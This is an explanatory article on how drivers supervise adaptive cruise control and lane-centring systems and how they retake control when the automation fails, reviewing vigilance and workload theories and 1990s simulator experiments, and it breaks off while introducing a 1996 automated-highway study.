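# Driver workload and the return to manual control when driving automation fails

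## What the car does, what the driver still does, and how both are measured

Driving automation controls a car's speed, steering, or both for minutes or hours at a time. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which maintains a car's speed and its distance from the traffic ahead, reached consumer cars in 1995. Carmakers have since added systems that also keep the car in its motorway lane while the driver's hands are off the wheel. With nearly all of these systems, the driver remains responsible for the journey and must notice when the system can no longer control the car properly and take over in time. Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have studied how much attention the remaining work takes, whether drivers stay alert while doing so little, and how quickly and how well they take over.

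### From holding a speed to holding a lane

Conventional cruise control only holds the car at a speed the driver picks. The controller compares that speed with the car's actual speed and adjusts the engine to remove the difference. The system doesn't measure the road ahead, so the driver has to judge the gap to the next car and brake when it shrinks.

ACC adds a forward sensor, usually a radar, which measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. The driver now chooses two things, a maximum speed and a headway, which is the gap expressed in seconds. Headway multiplied by the car's own speed gives the distance that the system tries to keep. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, a headway of 1.5 seconds comes to 46 metres. The controller then runs a loop many times a second. If the sensor finds no vehicle in the lane, the car holds the set speed. If it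 finds one, the controller compares the measured gap with the wanted gap, and a simple version of its rule looks like this:

acceleration = *a* × (measured gap − headway × own speed) + *b* × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that engineers tune for comfort. If the gap is too short or closing, the result is negative and the car slows. If the gap is too long, the result is positive and the car speeds up, but never past the set speed. When the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, the car returns to the set speed by itself.

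Engineers also limit ACC's braking, a restriction that Stanton and Young, in *A Proposed Psychological Model of Driving Automation*, call "limited authority". If the cap were 3 m/s², a little over a third of what a driver can get by braking hard on a dry road, a car doing 110 km/h would need about 156 metres to stop. ACC therefore suits ordinary changes in traffic speed and leaves hard braking to the driver or a separate emergency system.

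Lane centring applies the same principle to steering. A camera finds the painted lines, a computer calculates how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a motor turns the steering to reduce that distance. Ford's BlueCruise combines the two loops. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how it works. BlueCruise engages only if the lane has visible markings on both sides, the car is in the middle of it, and the driver is looking ahead with a hand on the wheel. The driver may then let go of the wheel on certain mapped highways at speeds up to 80 mph (129 km/h). On other roads the driver must keep hands on the wheel, and a sensor in the steering triggers a first warning after 15 seconds without any pressure on it.

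### From controlling to watching

Each step removes a different part of the driver's work. Conventional cruise control lets the driver rest the right foot. Stanton and Young point out that ACC also takes over some decisions, such as when to brake, and so relieves the driver of mental as well as physical work.

A driver using ACC alone, however, still has to steer, which leaves little chance to look away from the road for long. A 2014 review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, cites a 1984 finding that people who steer by hand have to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds. Lane centring keeps the car in its lane even when the driver is not looking, so whether drivers keep watching the road, as they are still required to, depends on their own discipline and on whatever monitoring the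 carmaker has fitted. In the Fords that the NTSB examined, a camera on the steering column triggered an alert once the driver had looked away for more than five continuous seconds.

The driver's remaining job is to supervise, which means watching the traffic and the car and comparing what the car does with what it should do. When the automation fails, the driver has to take back control at once, find out what state the car is in, work out what has gone wrong, and act.

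SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry, sorts these arrangements into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Controls speed or steering | Does the rest and watches the road | ACC |
| 2, partial automation | Controls speed and steering | Watches the road throughout | Ford BlueCruise |
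| 3, conditional automation | Drives within set limits | May look away, but takes over when asked | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives within set limits and needs no rescue there | Nothing, within those limits | Robotaxis |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing | None yet |

The vast majority of cars on sale in late 2026 are at Level 2 or below. In *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S.*, Rivers (2026) lists four Level 2 systems, all of which require an attentive driver: GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and a hands-free highway system that Mercedes is now bringing to California. In China, more than 60% of new passenger cars have Level 2 functions, according to a ministry figure that Ma (2026) quotes in *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets*.

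BMW and Mercedes have meanwhile pulled back from Level 3. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop its system from the 7 Series in April and that Mercedes was shelving Drive Pilot, which ran at up to 95 km/h. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. In December 2025, China's industry ministry cleared two electric saloons to use Level 3 in congested traffic on highways and urban expressways in Beijing and Chongqing, according to Yicai's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. In April, the consultancy TechInsights (2026) still described the Chinese programme as a set of regulated trials, not a commercial launch. Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in Chinese customers' cars in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars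 The West Will Never See* (2026).

GM plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets the driver look away from the road on highways, but its product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, Anderson distinguishes systems that need a human ready to take over from systems that do not, and wants GM to skip the first kind. Regulators instead distinguish Level 2 from Level 3, and the driver has different duties at each level.

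### What counts as a failure

"Failure" here covers both malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault, and design limits, because the distinction hardly matters to the driver. Equipment that works exactly as its engineers intended can still leave the driver heading for an obstacle. Stanton and Young expected early on that ACC would follow its program and that this would sometimes conflict with the driver's reading of the situation.

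The most consequential design limit is that above 65 mph (105 km/h), the ACC in the Fords that the NTSB examined does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. This includes a car that stopped before it came into range, but not one that brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it. Ford told the investigators that it chose this limit deliberately. At long range, the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for cars, so an ACC that braked for every stationary object would brake unnecessarily on busy highways and endanger the traffic behind. The trade-off is reasonable, but drivers had no easy way to learn of the limit because the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

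ACC can also lose its target when the car ahead drifts out of the radar's beam on a bend or changes lanes. The controller then accelerates to the set speed, as it would in an empty lane. The worst case is when the car ahead swerves around a stopped vehicle, because the radar loses its target and the system disregards stopped vehicles.

Because ACC controls only the car's acceleration, it can fail in four ways. It can brake or accelerate when it should not, or fail to do either when it should. Unwanted acceleration and failure to brake endanger the driver immediately because both shorten the distance to whatever is ahead. If the car fails to accelerate, it goes slower than the driver wanted, which the driver can correct by pressing the accelerator. Needless braking widens the gap ahead but risks a rear-end collision if the driver behind is too close to react in time.

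These failures also differ in how easily a driver notices them. Needless braking throws the driver forward against the belt, but missing braking produces no sensation, so the driver can notice it only by looking at the road. A Level 3 car is supposed to ask the driver to take over before it reaches its limits, whereas a Level 2 car may give no warning. In an experiment published in 1997, Southampton researchers studied the dangerous kind of failure by making a simulated ACC fail behind another car.

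### Time to collision

Researchers usually measure the urgency of such a moment by time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), the time to collision with a stopped car 100 metres ahead is 100 ÷ 30.6 = 3.3 seconds. If that car were doing 80 km/h, the gap would close at 8.3 m/s and the time to collision would be 12 seconds. Time to collision is infinite behind a car travelling at the same speed, however short the gap, so researchers often report headway as well.

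Braking hard on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², the car needs 58 metres to stop. That leaves the driver 42 metres, or 1.4 of the 3.3 seconds, to notice the stopped car, recognise that the automation is not dealing with it, and get the brakes fully on. Steering around it may still work a little later if the next lane is free. ACC of Ford's design would not help, because 110 km/h is above its threshold. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, might, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence when high speed combines with conditions such as darkness. The Ford camera tolerated five seconds of looking away, during which a car at this speed covers 153 metres.

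### Workload, situation awareness and vigilance

How well a driver uses those 1.4 seconds depends on the state the automation has left them in, which researchers describe with three main concepts.

Mental workload is the share of a person's attention that a task demands. Stanton and Young note that the field has no universally accepted definition. Many writers borrow an analogy from physics, in which the demands of the task are the stress and the effect on the person is the strain. On that view, the same stretch of motorway can load a novice heavily and an experienced driver hardly at all. De Winter and colleagues instead define workload by how it is measured, as the result of questionnaires or tests of the effort or difficulty the driver experiences. Too much demand overwhelms people, and too little, called underload, may also impair their performance.

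Situation awareness is "knowing what's going on so you can figure out what to do", a phrase the same review borrows. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A driver may see brake lights two cars ahead (the first level), realise that a queue is forming (the second), and foresee that the car in between will swerve or stop (the third). An inattentive supervisor may lose the first level by not looking, but a driver can also look straight at the queue and wrongly expect the ACC to handle it. Experimenters can test situation awareness by freezing a driving simulator without notice, blanking the screens, and asking the driver what was on the road. They can also infer it from eye movements, or from how the driver responds when something goes wrong.

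Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period. It tends to decline over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Supervising a car that almost never fails requires vigilance because the driver is watching for very rare signals. Workload, by contrast, is how demanding the task is for the driver at a given moment.

### Three ways to measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask drivers to rate it. The most common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The Rating Scale Mental Effort instead uses a single line 150 millimetres long. De Winter and colleagues converted both to percentages to compare studies. A weakness of ratings is that drivers usually give them after the drive,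 for the drive as a whole. If a driver steered by hand for part of the way, the score reflects both manual and automated driving, so their review excluded ratings from studies in which drivers used the automation for less than 75% of the time.

A second method gives the driver an extra task to do only when driving allows, such as answering simple questions on a dashboard screen. More correct answers mean that driving leaves more attention spare. The weakness of a screen task is that the driver cannot look at the screen and the road at the same time. Across 12 studies in the same review, drivers with ACC completed 112% as many display tasks as manual drivers, and drivers whose cars also steered completed 261%. Some of that increase may reflect a lighter mental load, but some of it occurs because people who don't have to steer can look at a screen for longer. A spoken task avoids this problem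 because the driver can answer without looking away from the road.

The third method is to measure bodily signals such as heart rate. These can be recorded throughout the drive without interrupting it, so they can show changes from minute to minute, whereas a questionnaire gives one figure at the end. But heart rate also responds to fear, fatigue and physical effort. When the car takes over the pedals and steering, the driver's arms and legs rest too, so a slower pulse may reflect reduced physical effort as much as reduced mental workload.

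## Theories of why supervising a machine is hard

Most psychologists who have studied people supervising machines expect a driver whose car holds its own speed and lane to notice a failure later than a driver who is busy steering, even though the supervising driver has attention to spare. Their theories grew out of work on radar watches, process plants and airliners, and they lead to conflicting advice about cars: giving the driver more to do, giving the driver less to do, showing more of what the car is doing, or no longer asking people to supervise it.

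### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines on long flights. Although trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his test, described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one equal step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it.

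Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. A half-hour break fully restored it. The National Academies put the loss at about 10 percent after 30 minutes. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

If supervising driving automation is like the watch-keeping task Mackworth studied, more drivers should miss a failure 30 minutes into a motorway journey than two minutes into it. A stop or a spell of manual driving should reverse this decline. The rarity of failures should make drivers even more likely to miss them, because people detect signals less accurately as signals become scarcer. Mackworth's participants had a signal every 100 seconds on average, whereas a driver may go for weeks without a failure.

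A road offers more to look at than a blank clock face, though, and experiments have given conflicting results on the effect of a richer scene. In one that the National Academies cite, people watched three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. Only tests with drivers can show which of these tasks motorway driving resembles.

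Researchers also disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, describes three possibilities. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from its background, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop attending for a while because they look away or daydream. Recent work has weakened the case for worsening perception. One group re-analysed a large data set with a method that allows for lapses of attention, and found evidence of lapses instead of worse perception.

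A driver who demands more evidence sees the gap shrinking and waits to be sure that the ACC won't brake, while a driver whose attention has lapsed doesn't notice that it is shrinking. Explaining ACC's limits to drivers might shorten the wait, but it wouldn't prevent lapses in attention.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who regard a plant's operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The main one is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual because the plant is behaving abnormally.

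Manual skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act immediately must do so with minimal information.

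In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that an operator could properly supervise an automated system while it was working. She cited Mackworth's finding that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She added that companies install computers because they make decisions faster and better than people, so a person cannot check those decisions as they happen. She called the monitor's task "impossible". Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, she wrote, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking only for hands on the wheel has the same weakness, because a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

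Bainbridge's argument predicts that drivers will take back control clumsily. They will brake too hard or too late, have to correct their own corrections, and choose a way out before knowing whether the next lane is free. It also predicts that someone who has used automation daily for years will take over worse than someone who bought the car last week, which a one-hour simulator session cannot test. Drivers still get practice on roads where the automation doesn't work, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. But Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Automated driving may likewise rely on the skills of drivers who learned before adaptive cruise control.

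She did not think training could solve every case. Manual shutdown is workable, she wrote, if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. An automation failure with a stopped car 3.3 seconds ahead belongs to this second group.

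### Silent corrections

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted much of this explanation but blamed poor feedback instead of automation itself. One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled into a dive and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

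Norman then imagined that the captain had handed control to the first officer. To the captain, the flying would be just as automatic, but a human colleague would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the reason. Autopilots of the time gave no such feedback because they could work without it. Designers treated their task as complete when the device worked, and the people supervising it came second. Norman concluded that automation was at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over routine control but not to cope with every abnormality or keep people informed. He wanted designers to make it either more intelligent or less.

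Lane centring can hide a problem in the same way. If it steers steadily harder against a side wind, the driver feels the car going straight until the system reaches its limit. On Norman's account, a driver who could see how hard the system was steering, or whether the radar was still tracking the car ahead, should notice a failure earlier, even late in a long drive.

Norman's own evidence shows how hard it is to design feedback that people notice. The 747's autopilot gave a sign by physically turning the control wheel, but nobody noticed. Norman took part in a simulator re-enactment of a similar incident, a fuel leak that an autopilot had masked. The second officer also missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. Feedback therefore has to attract attention, and Norman admitted that designers did not yet know how to make it do so without nagging. In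 a later essay on automated cars, he added that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" partly because the people supervising it become complacent.

### Complacency and being out of the loop

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, looked for that effect in the laboratory. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

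After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught them very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that people with the constant routine could monitor it but attended to other tasks because they had not learned to doubt it. Stanton and Young cite a compatible idea from research on trust, that supervisors come to trust a consistent system more readily than an erratic one.

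This theory predicts that a driver is most likely to miss a failure when the car has performed consistently for a while and the driver has something else to do, such as reading a message. A driver who only watches the road should do well, which is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's finding that watchers with no other task still missed signals. The theory also implies that drivers would be more watchful if the car made occasional errors. Bainbridge had already warned against creating artificial failures for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting the system. Parasuraman and Riley later called this kind of overreliance "misuse". They listed workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state is among the factors that affect monitoring.

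A 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris focused more on what people understand than on where they look. Participants made navigation decisions using an expert system, a program that recommends or makes such decisions, and different groups gave it different amounts of control. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide by themselves. They knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people passively receiving results instead of actively working on the problem.

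The theory predicts that even a driver who has seen the queue ahead will be slow to understand the situation. A driver who keeps part of the task should recover better, which favours ACC alone over ACC with lane centring. However, the experiment tested route choice, which takes longer than emergency braking, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any prediction of how many seconds a driver will need.

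### Attention that shrinks

None of these theories quite explains why a driver who is alert, well informed and free of distractions should struggle with an emergency of ordinary difficulty. In *Malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that attentional capacity changes with demand, whereas many theories of attention treat capacity as fixed and expect performance to suffer only when demand exceeds it. In a companion paper, *Attention and automation*, they described capacity as shrinking to accommodate a lighter workload.

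Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has at most 100 units of attention, manual motorway driving uses 50, supervising the automation uses 20, and an emergency requires 80. If the maximum is fixed, both the manual driver and the supervisor can meet the emergency, and the supervisor has more attention to spare when it begins. If the supervisor's capacity has instead shrunk to 40, the emergency requires twice the attention available, although the same person could have handled it a few minutes after driving by hand.

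The theory must also assume that capacity recovers more slowly than the emergency develops. If it returned as soon as demand rose, the driver would have full capacity in the emergency. Mark Young has since described the danger in similar terms, saying that long periods of low engagement leave people ill prepared for a sudden spike in demand.

In 2002, Young and Stanton compared four levels of automation in a driving simulator to study whether drivers' attentional capacity shrinks when their workload is low. Their earlier report, *Automotive automation* (1997), describes a similar comparison, in which participants spent ten minutes each on manual driving, adaptive cruise control (ACC), automatic steering, and both systems together, always following a car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h). In the 2002 experiment, drivers also did a secondary task while the researchers recorded their eye movements.

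Because drivers who don't have to steer can look at a screen for longer, Young and Stanton compared the correct answers with the looking time:

index of capacity = correct answers ÷ seconds spent looking at the secondary task

The reasoning goes that drivers should give about as many answers per second of looking with automation as without it if their capacity is fixed, and fewer if it shrinks. This rate fell as workload fell, which Young and Stanton took as full support for their theory.

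Differences in where drivers look while thinking could also produce this pattern. Suppose each answer takes one second of looking and one second of thinking. A manual driver who looks back at the road while thinking gives one answer per second of looking. A driver with automatic steering who keeps looking at the screen while thinking gives half an answer per second of looking. The index is halved, although both drivers have the same capacity and work at the same speed.

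A driver with plenty of time may also feel no need to hurry, which would reduce effort, not capacity. Or a driver who is uneasy about the automation may keep part of their attention on the road while looking at the screen, so the low index would then reflect harder monitoring. A spoken task would be a fairer test, as would an emergency that happens when drivers in every condition are already looking ahead.

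### Too little work or too much

Young and Stanton's theory belongs to an older tradition that sees monitoring as dull and undemanding. As Grier et al. (2003) summarise it, the task demands too little to keep the watcher aroused, so detection declines. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews rejected this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They reviewed studies of different kinds of task, ratings of workload, brain measures and stress, and concluded that watching is hard work. People finish a session less engaged and more distressed, and the change is larger when the task is harder. In their account, detection declines because watching uses up a limited supply of attention. Helton and Russell (2015) call the two views "under-load" and "over-load", and specify that the supply consists of particular executive resources rather than general willpower.

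Both theories predict that a supervising driver will miss failures, so a missed failure alone is not evidence for one over the other. Researchers have to change the driver's task to tell the theories apart.

| Change | If the watcher has too little to do | If watching drains the watcher | Result in monitoring experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the stream of events to check | Slower decline | Faster decline | Faster decline (National Academies) |
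| Send an encouraging message midway | Better detection | Little change | Sharp improvement (Shalev, on Mackworth) |
| Add other tasks | Better detection, up to a point | Worse detection | Failures missed under constant reliability (Parasuraman and colleagues) |
| Allow a rest | Recovery | Recovery | Full recovery (Shalev, on Mackworth) |

The results in the table are split between the overload and underload theories. The effect of the encouraging message is hard to explain by overload, because a telephone call does not replenish an exhausted supply of attention. It is just as hard to explain the effect of faster events by underload. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) found that heart rate fell as a long watch went on, which suggested boredom rather than strain. Workload ratings are less decisive than they look, because a bored person may find it an effort just to stay on the task.

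The clearest test of whether supervising automation underloads drivers or drains them would be an unannounced failure after a long automated drive, during which some drivers do a light spoken task and others only watch. Drivers with the task should respond sooner if underload is the problem, and later if watching is draining. The experiment would need several levels of task difficulty, because the National Academies cite work in which extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level and then did harm. Both explanations may also hold for the same driver at different moments. Young and Stanton pointed out in 1997 that automation can underload people while it works and overload them when it fails.

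### Explanations or labels

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that "complacency" and "situation awareness" explain anything. If a driver fails to brake when the ACC ignores a stopped car, an investigator might conclude that the driver was complacent and cite the failure to brake as evidence. "Complacency" is then just another name for the event, and since every missed failure confirms it, no observation could prove it wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to replace such broad terms with specific processes that they could measure. Dekker returned to the argument in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, citing John Flach's earlier warning that models linking complacency to lost awareness are circular.

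Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can use behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires to measure situation awareness, workload and trust separately from the performance these concepts are meant to explain. Two drivers may brake equally well although one has hardly any attention to spare, and a driver who knows exactly what is ahead may still brake badly. The three researchers also argued that it matters which concept applies, because each calls for a different remedy.

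The reply is convincing for situation awareness when an experimenter freezes the simulator and questions the driver before anything has gone wrong, but it is less convincing for complacency. In the 1993 experiment, the missed malfunctions were the evidence of complacency, so using complacency to explain them is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel described. The finding doesn't depend on the term, however, because the researchers controlled the automated routine's reliability, and keeping it constant caused people who had other tasks to miss more malfunctions.

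Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove poor monitoring. If a system rarely fails, it is sensible to check it only occasionally, and someone who does so will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To call a driver complacent, a researcher has to show that the driver looked at the road less often than the risk warranted. Researchers can make that comparison with eye-tracking on every drive, including those where nothing goes wrong.

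## The first failure experiments, 1995 to 1999

Between 1995 and 1999, researchers in Sweden, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States put drivers in simulators, let automation do part of the driving, and then made the automation malfunction or put it in a situation it could not handle. Simulators allowed them to stage near-collisions without hurting anyone and to test equipment that carmakers were not yet selling.

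Some of the experiments concerned ACC, which had just reached the market. Others concerned the automated highway, where cars would steer themselves and control their own speed in a reserved lane, in strings with only a few metres between cars. American engineers demonstrated such strings on a highway in San Diego in 1997. Soon afterwards, the project's stakeholders judged a fully automated highway to be "too much of a 'conceptual leap'", as de Winter and colleagues recount. The automated highway experiments remain relevant because drivers of Level 2 and Level 3 cars now hand over the same two tasks, speed control and steering.

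### Approaching a stationary queue

Nilsson (1995), in *Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations*, compared 20 drivers in a moving simulator at VTI, the Swedish road and transport research institute. Ten drove with ACC and ten without. Both groups met three critical situations: another vehicle suddenly pulled out in front, the car ahead braked harder than the ACC could, and the driver came up behind a stationary queue on a motorway. When the car ahead braked, the ACC sounded a warning on reaching its limit. It did not respond to stationary vehicles, much like the Ford system that the NTSB later examined, and it gave no warning of the queue.

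Both groups avoided a collision in the first two situations, and the drivers with ACC braked slightly sooner. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers with ACC reacted in 1.11 seconds when the vehicle pulled out and 1.33 seconds when the car ahead braked hard, compared with 1.17 and 1.49 seconds for drivers without it. However, four of the ten drivers with ACC ran into the queue, compared with one of the ten without.

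Accounts of that result differ. Carsten and Nilsson (2001), in *Safety Assessment of Driver Assistance Systems*, report that five ACC drivers crashed, and Nilsson had run the original experiment. On either count, the sample is too small to rule out chance. If ACC made no difference and five of the 20 drivers would have crashed anyway, four or more of those five would be in the same group about 30% of the time. With six crashes, five or more would be in the same group about 14% of the time.

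A larger British experiment, described by Carsten and Nilsson, makes chance a less likely explanation. Researchers at Loughborough University had 56 drivers, half of them with ACC, meet a stationary queue at the end of an hour's drive on a two-lane highway. The drivers with ACC let the time to collision fall significantly lower before they got the car under control. This measure needs fewer participants than a count of crashes because every driver provides a measurement, including those who stopped in time.

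ACC users did worse only at the queue, and Nilsson attributed this to their expectations. She thought that drivers assumed the ACC would deal with the queue because it had already dealt with similar situations on the same drive, and that they realised too late that it would not. Drivers rated their workload at 31 out of 100 with ACC and 34 without, a difference too small to matter, and she found no sign that the ACC group was less alert.

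Carsten and Nilsson add a reason why such expectations form easily. Some ACC systems could brake hard enough to handle 80 or 90 percent of drivers' normal braking. A driver who has watched the car do nearly all the slowing has had little chance to learn the limit of its braking, and may come to treat a comfort feature as protection against collisions.

If a driver at 110 km/h would normally start braking gently 156 metres from a queue but instead waits to see whether the ACC will brake, the car will be only 58 metres from the queue after 3.2 seconds. Beyond that point, even hard braking will not stop it in time.

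If Nilsson's explanation is right, these crashes had little to do with boredom or exhaustion, the two rival explanations for poor monitoring. The driver may have been looking straight at the queue. But her evidence against those explanations is weaker than it looks, because a workload rating for a whole drive would not reflect a lapse of a few seconds just before the queue.

Hogema and Janssen (1996), in *Effects of intelligent cruise control on driving behaviour*, studied how drivers cope when a situation demands harder braking than intelligent cruise control, an early name for ACC, can supply. According to the summary in Dragutinovic, Brookhuis and colleagues (2005), *Behavioural effects of Advanced Cruise Control Use*, the experiment had only 12 participants and used a fixed-base simulator, one whose cab does not move. In the critical scenarios, drivers reacted later with the system than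 without it.

Hogema and Janssen also tested an early idea for keeping the driver involved. One version of their system worked only while the driver's foot was on the accelerator, and the other let the driver take it off. Driving behaviour did not differ between the versions, but drivers strongly preferred to take their foot off. Both versions had advantages in ordinary traffic, as drivers kept a steadier speed and gap with the system and chose a lower speed on an open road.

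Drivers reacted late mainly in the first runs of the experiment. They may have learned what the system could not do, which would suggest that the danger is greatest for new owners. Or they may have learned to expect emergencies during the experiment. Only the first kind of learning would help on a real road, where a driver may go months without an emergency.

Other simulator studies of the period gave mixed results. In 1994 Hogema, van der Horst and Janssen found that drivers braked later with ACC, in an experiment with 60 drivers. In 1996 van der Hulst, Rothengatter and Heino compared groups of 20 and found that drivers with ACC let the time to collision fall lower in critical situations on a highway. But in 1999 Kondo and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly 11 drivers braked with and without ACC in four events that required hard braking.

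### An ACC that accelerated into the car ahead

Stanton, Young and McCaulder (1997), at the University of Southampton, simulated an ACC malfunction, whereas the ACC in Nilsson's experiment worked as designed. Their participants were 12 students, six men and six women, with an average age of 21 and a little over three years' driving experience.

The drivers sat in the front half of a Ford Orion, which did not move, and looked at a computer-generated road on a screen. *Taking the load off* (Young and Stanton, 2004) describes the same simulator in a later experiment. The screen filled about 40 degrees of the driver's view from side to side, and a car 200 metres ahead was one pixel wide.

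Each student did three two-minute drives behind a car that held a steady 80 km/h. They drove by hand first, then with ACC, and then with an ACC that failed. While driving, they could also do a secondary task, which was to judge whether pairs of figures, one of them sometimes rotated, were the same.

Students gave an average of 22.2 correct answers when driving by hand and 31.3 with adaptive cruise control (ACC), a rise of 41%. On the third drive, the ACC accelerated towards the car ahead without any warning. Four of the 12 students ran into it. Two avoided it by steering alone, and the other six by steering and braking.

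In a failure of this kind, most of the time available for recovery passes before the danger is obvious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is following 30 metres behind another at the same speed when its ACC begins to accelerate at 1 m/s². After one second, the gap has shrunk by half a metre, which a driver would hardly notice on a screen. After 5.5 seconds, half of the gap is left, but the car closes the rest in the next 2.3 seconds and hits the one ahead with a speed difference of 28 km/h.

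In a real car, the driver might also feel the acceleration, which a stationary simulator cab cannot reproduce. De Winter and colleagues cite a 1998 on-road trial in which drivers valued feeling the ACC start to slow the car because it drew their attention to a developing conflict. The Southampton students had only the picture, the speedometer and any simulated sounds. Some might have noticed the malfunction sooner on a road.

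The sample of 12 students, four of whom crashed, is also too small to estimate precisely how often drivers in general would fail. The result is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 10% and 65%. The students were young and had little driving experience, so even a precise figure for them might not apply to older drivers, who bought most of the expensive cars that first offered ACC.

Nobody in the experiment faced the same emergency while driving by hand. The researchers could not have made a manual driver's foot press the accelerator, but they could have made the car ahead brake so that the gap closed at the same rate. Some of the four crashes may therefore be due to the difficulty of the emergency or the crude simulator. The experiment shows that some drivers did not recover from this failure, but not how many of them would also have crashed while driving by hand.

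The secondary-task result has a separate flaw, which Young and Stanton conceded in 2004. Every student drove by hand first and with ACC second, so all of them had practised the figures task before using ACC. Young and Stanton wrote that practice was a more likely explanation for the higher score than a lighter workload. In their 2002 experiment, which used the same simulator and secondary task but ten-minute drives, ACC alone had not increased spare attention.

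The researchers explained that they couldn't properly balance the order of the drives because the experiment was about failure. Once a driver has seen the ACC accelerate into another car, any later drive with it is no longer a test of ordinary use. That is a good reason for putting the failure last, but it doesn't explain the order of the first two drives. Half of the students could have used the working ACC before driving by hand, which would have let the researchers separate the effect of practice from that of ACC.

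The correction weakens a common reading of the experiment, that ACC lowered the students' workload and the lower workload caused a third of them to crash. A third did crash, but the experiment no longer provides evidence that workload had fallen beforehand. Young and Stanton's 2004 experiments later established when ACC does lower workload.

### Taking over with 20 seconds' notice

The US Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996) concerns the opposite case, a planned handover with plenty of warning. John Bloomfield and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied whether drivers could take over when an automated highway lost some of its functions for a short stretch. They recruited 60 drivers, half aged 25 to 34 and half aged 65 or over, and used a simulator with a Ford saloon mounted on a moving platform.

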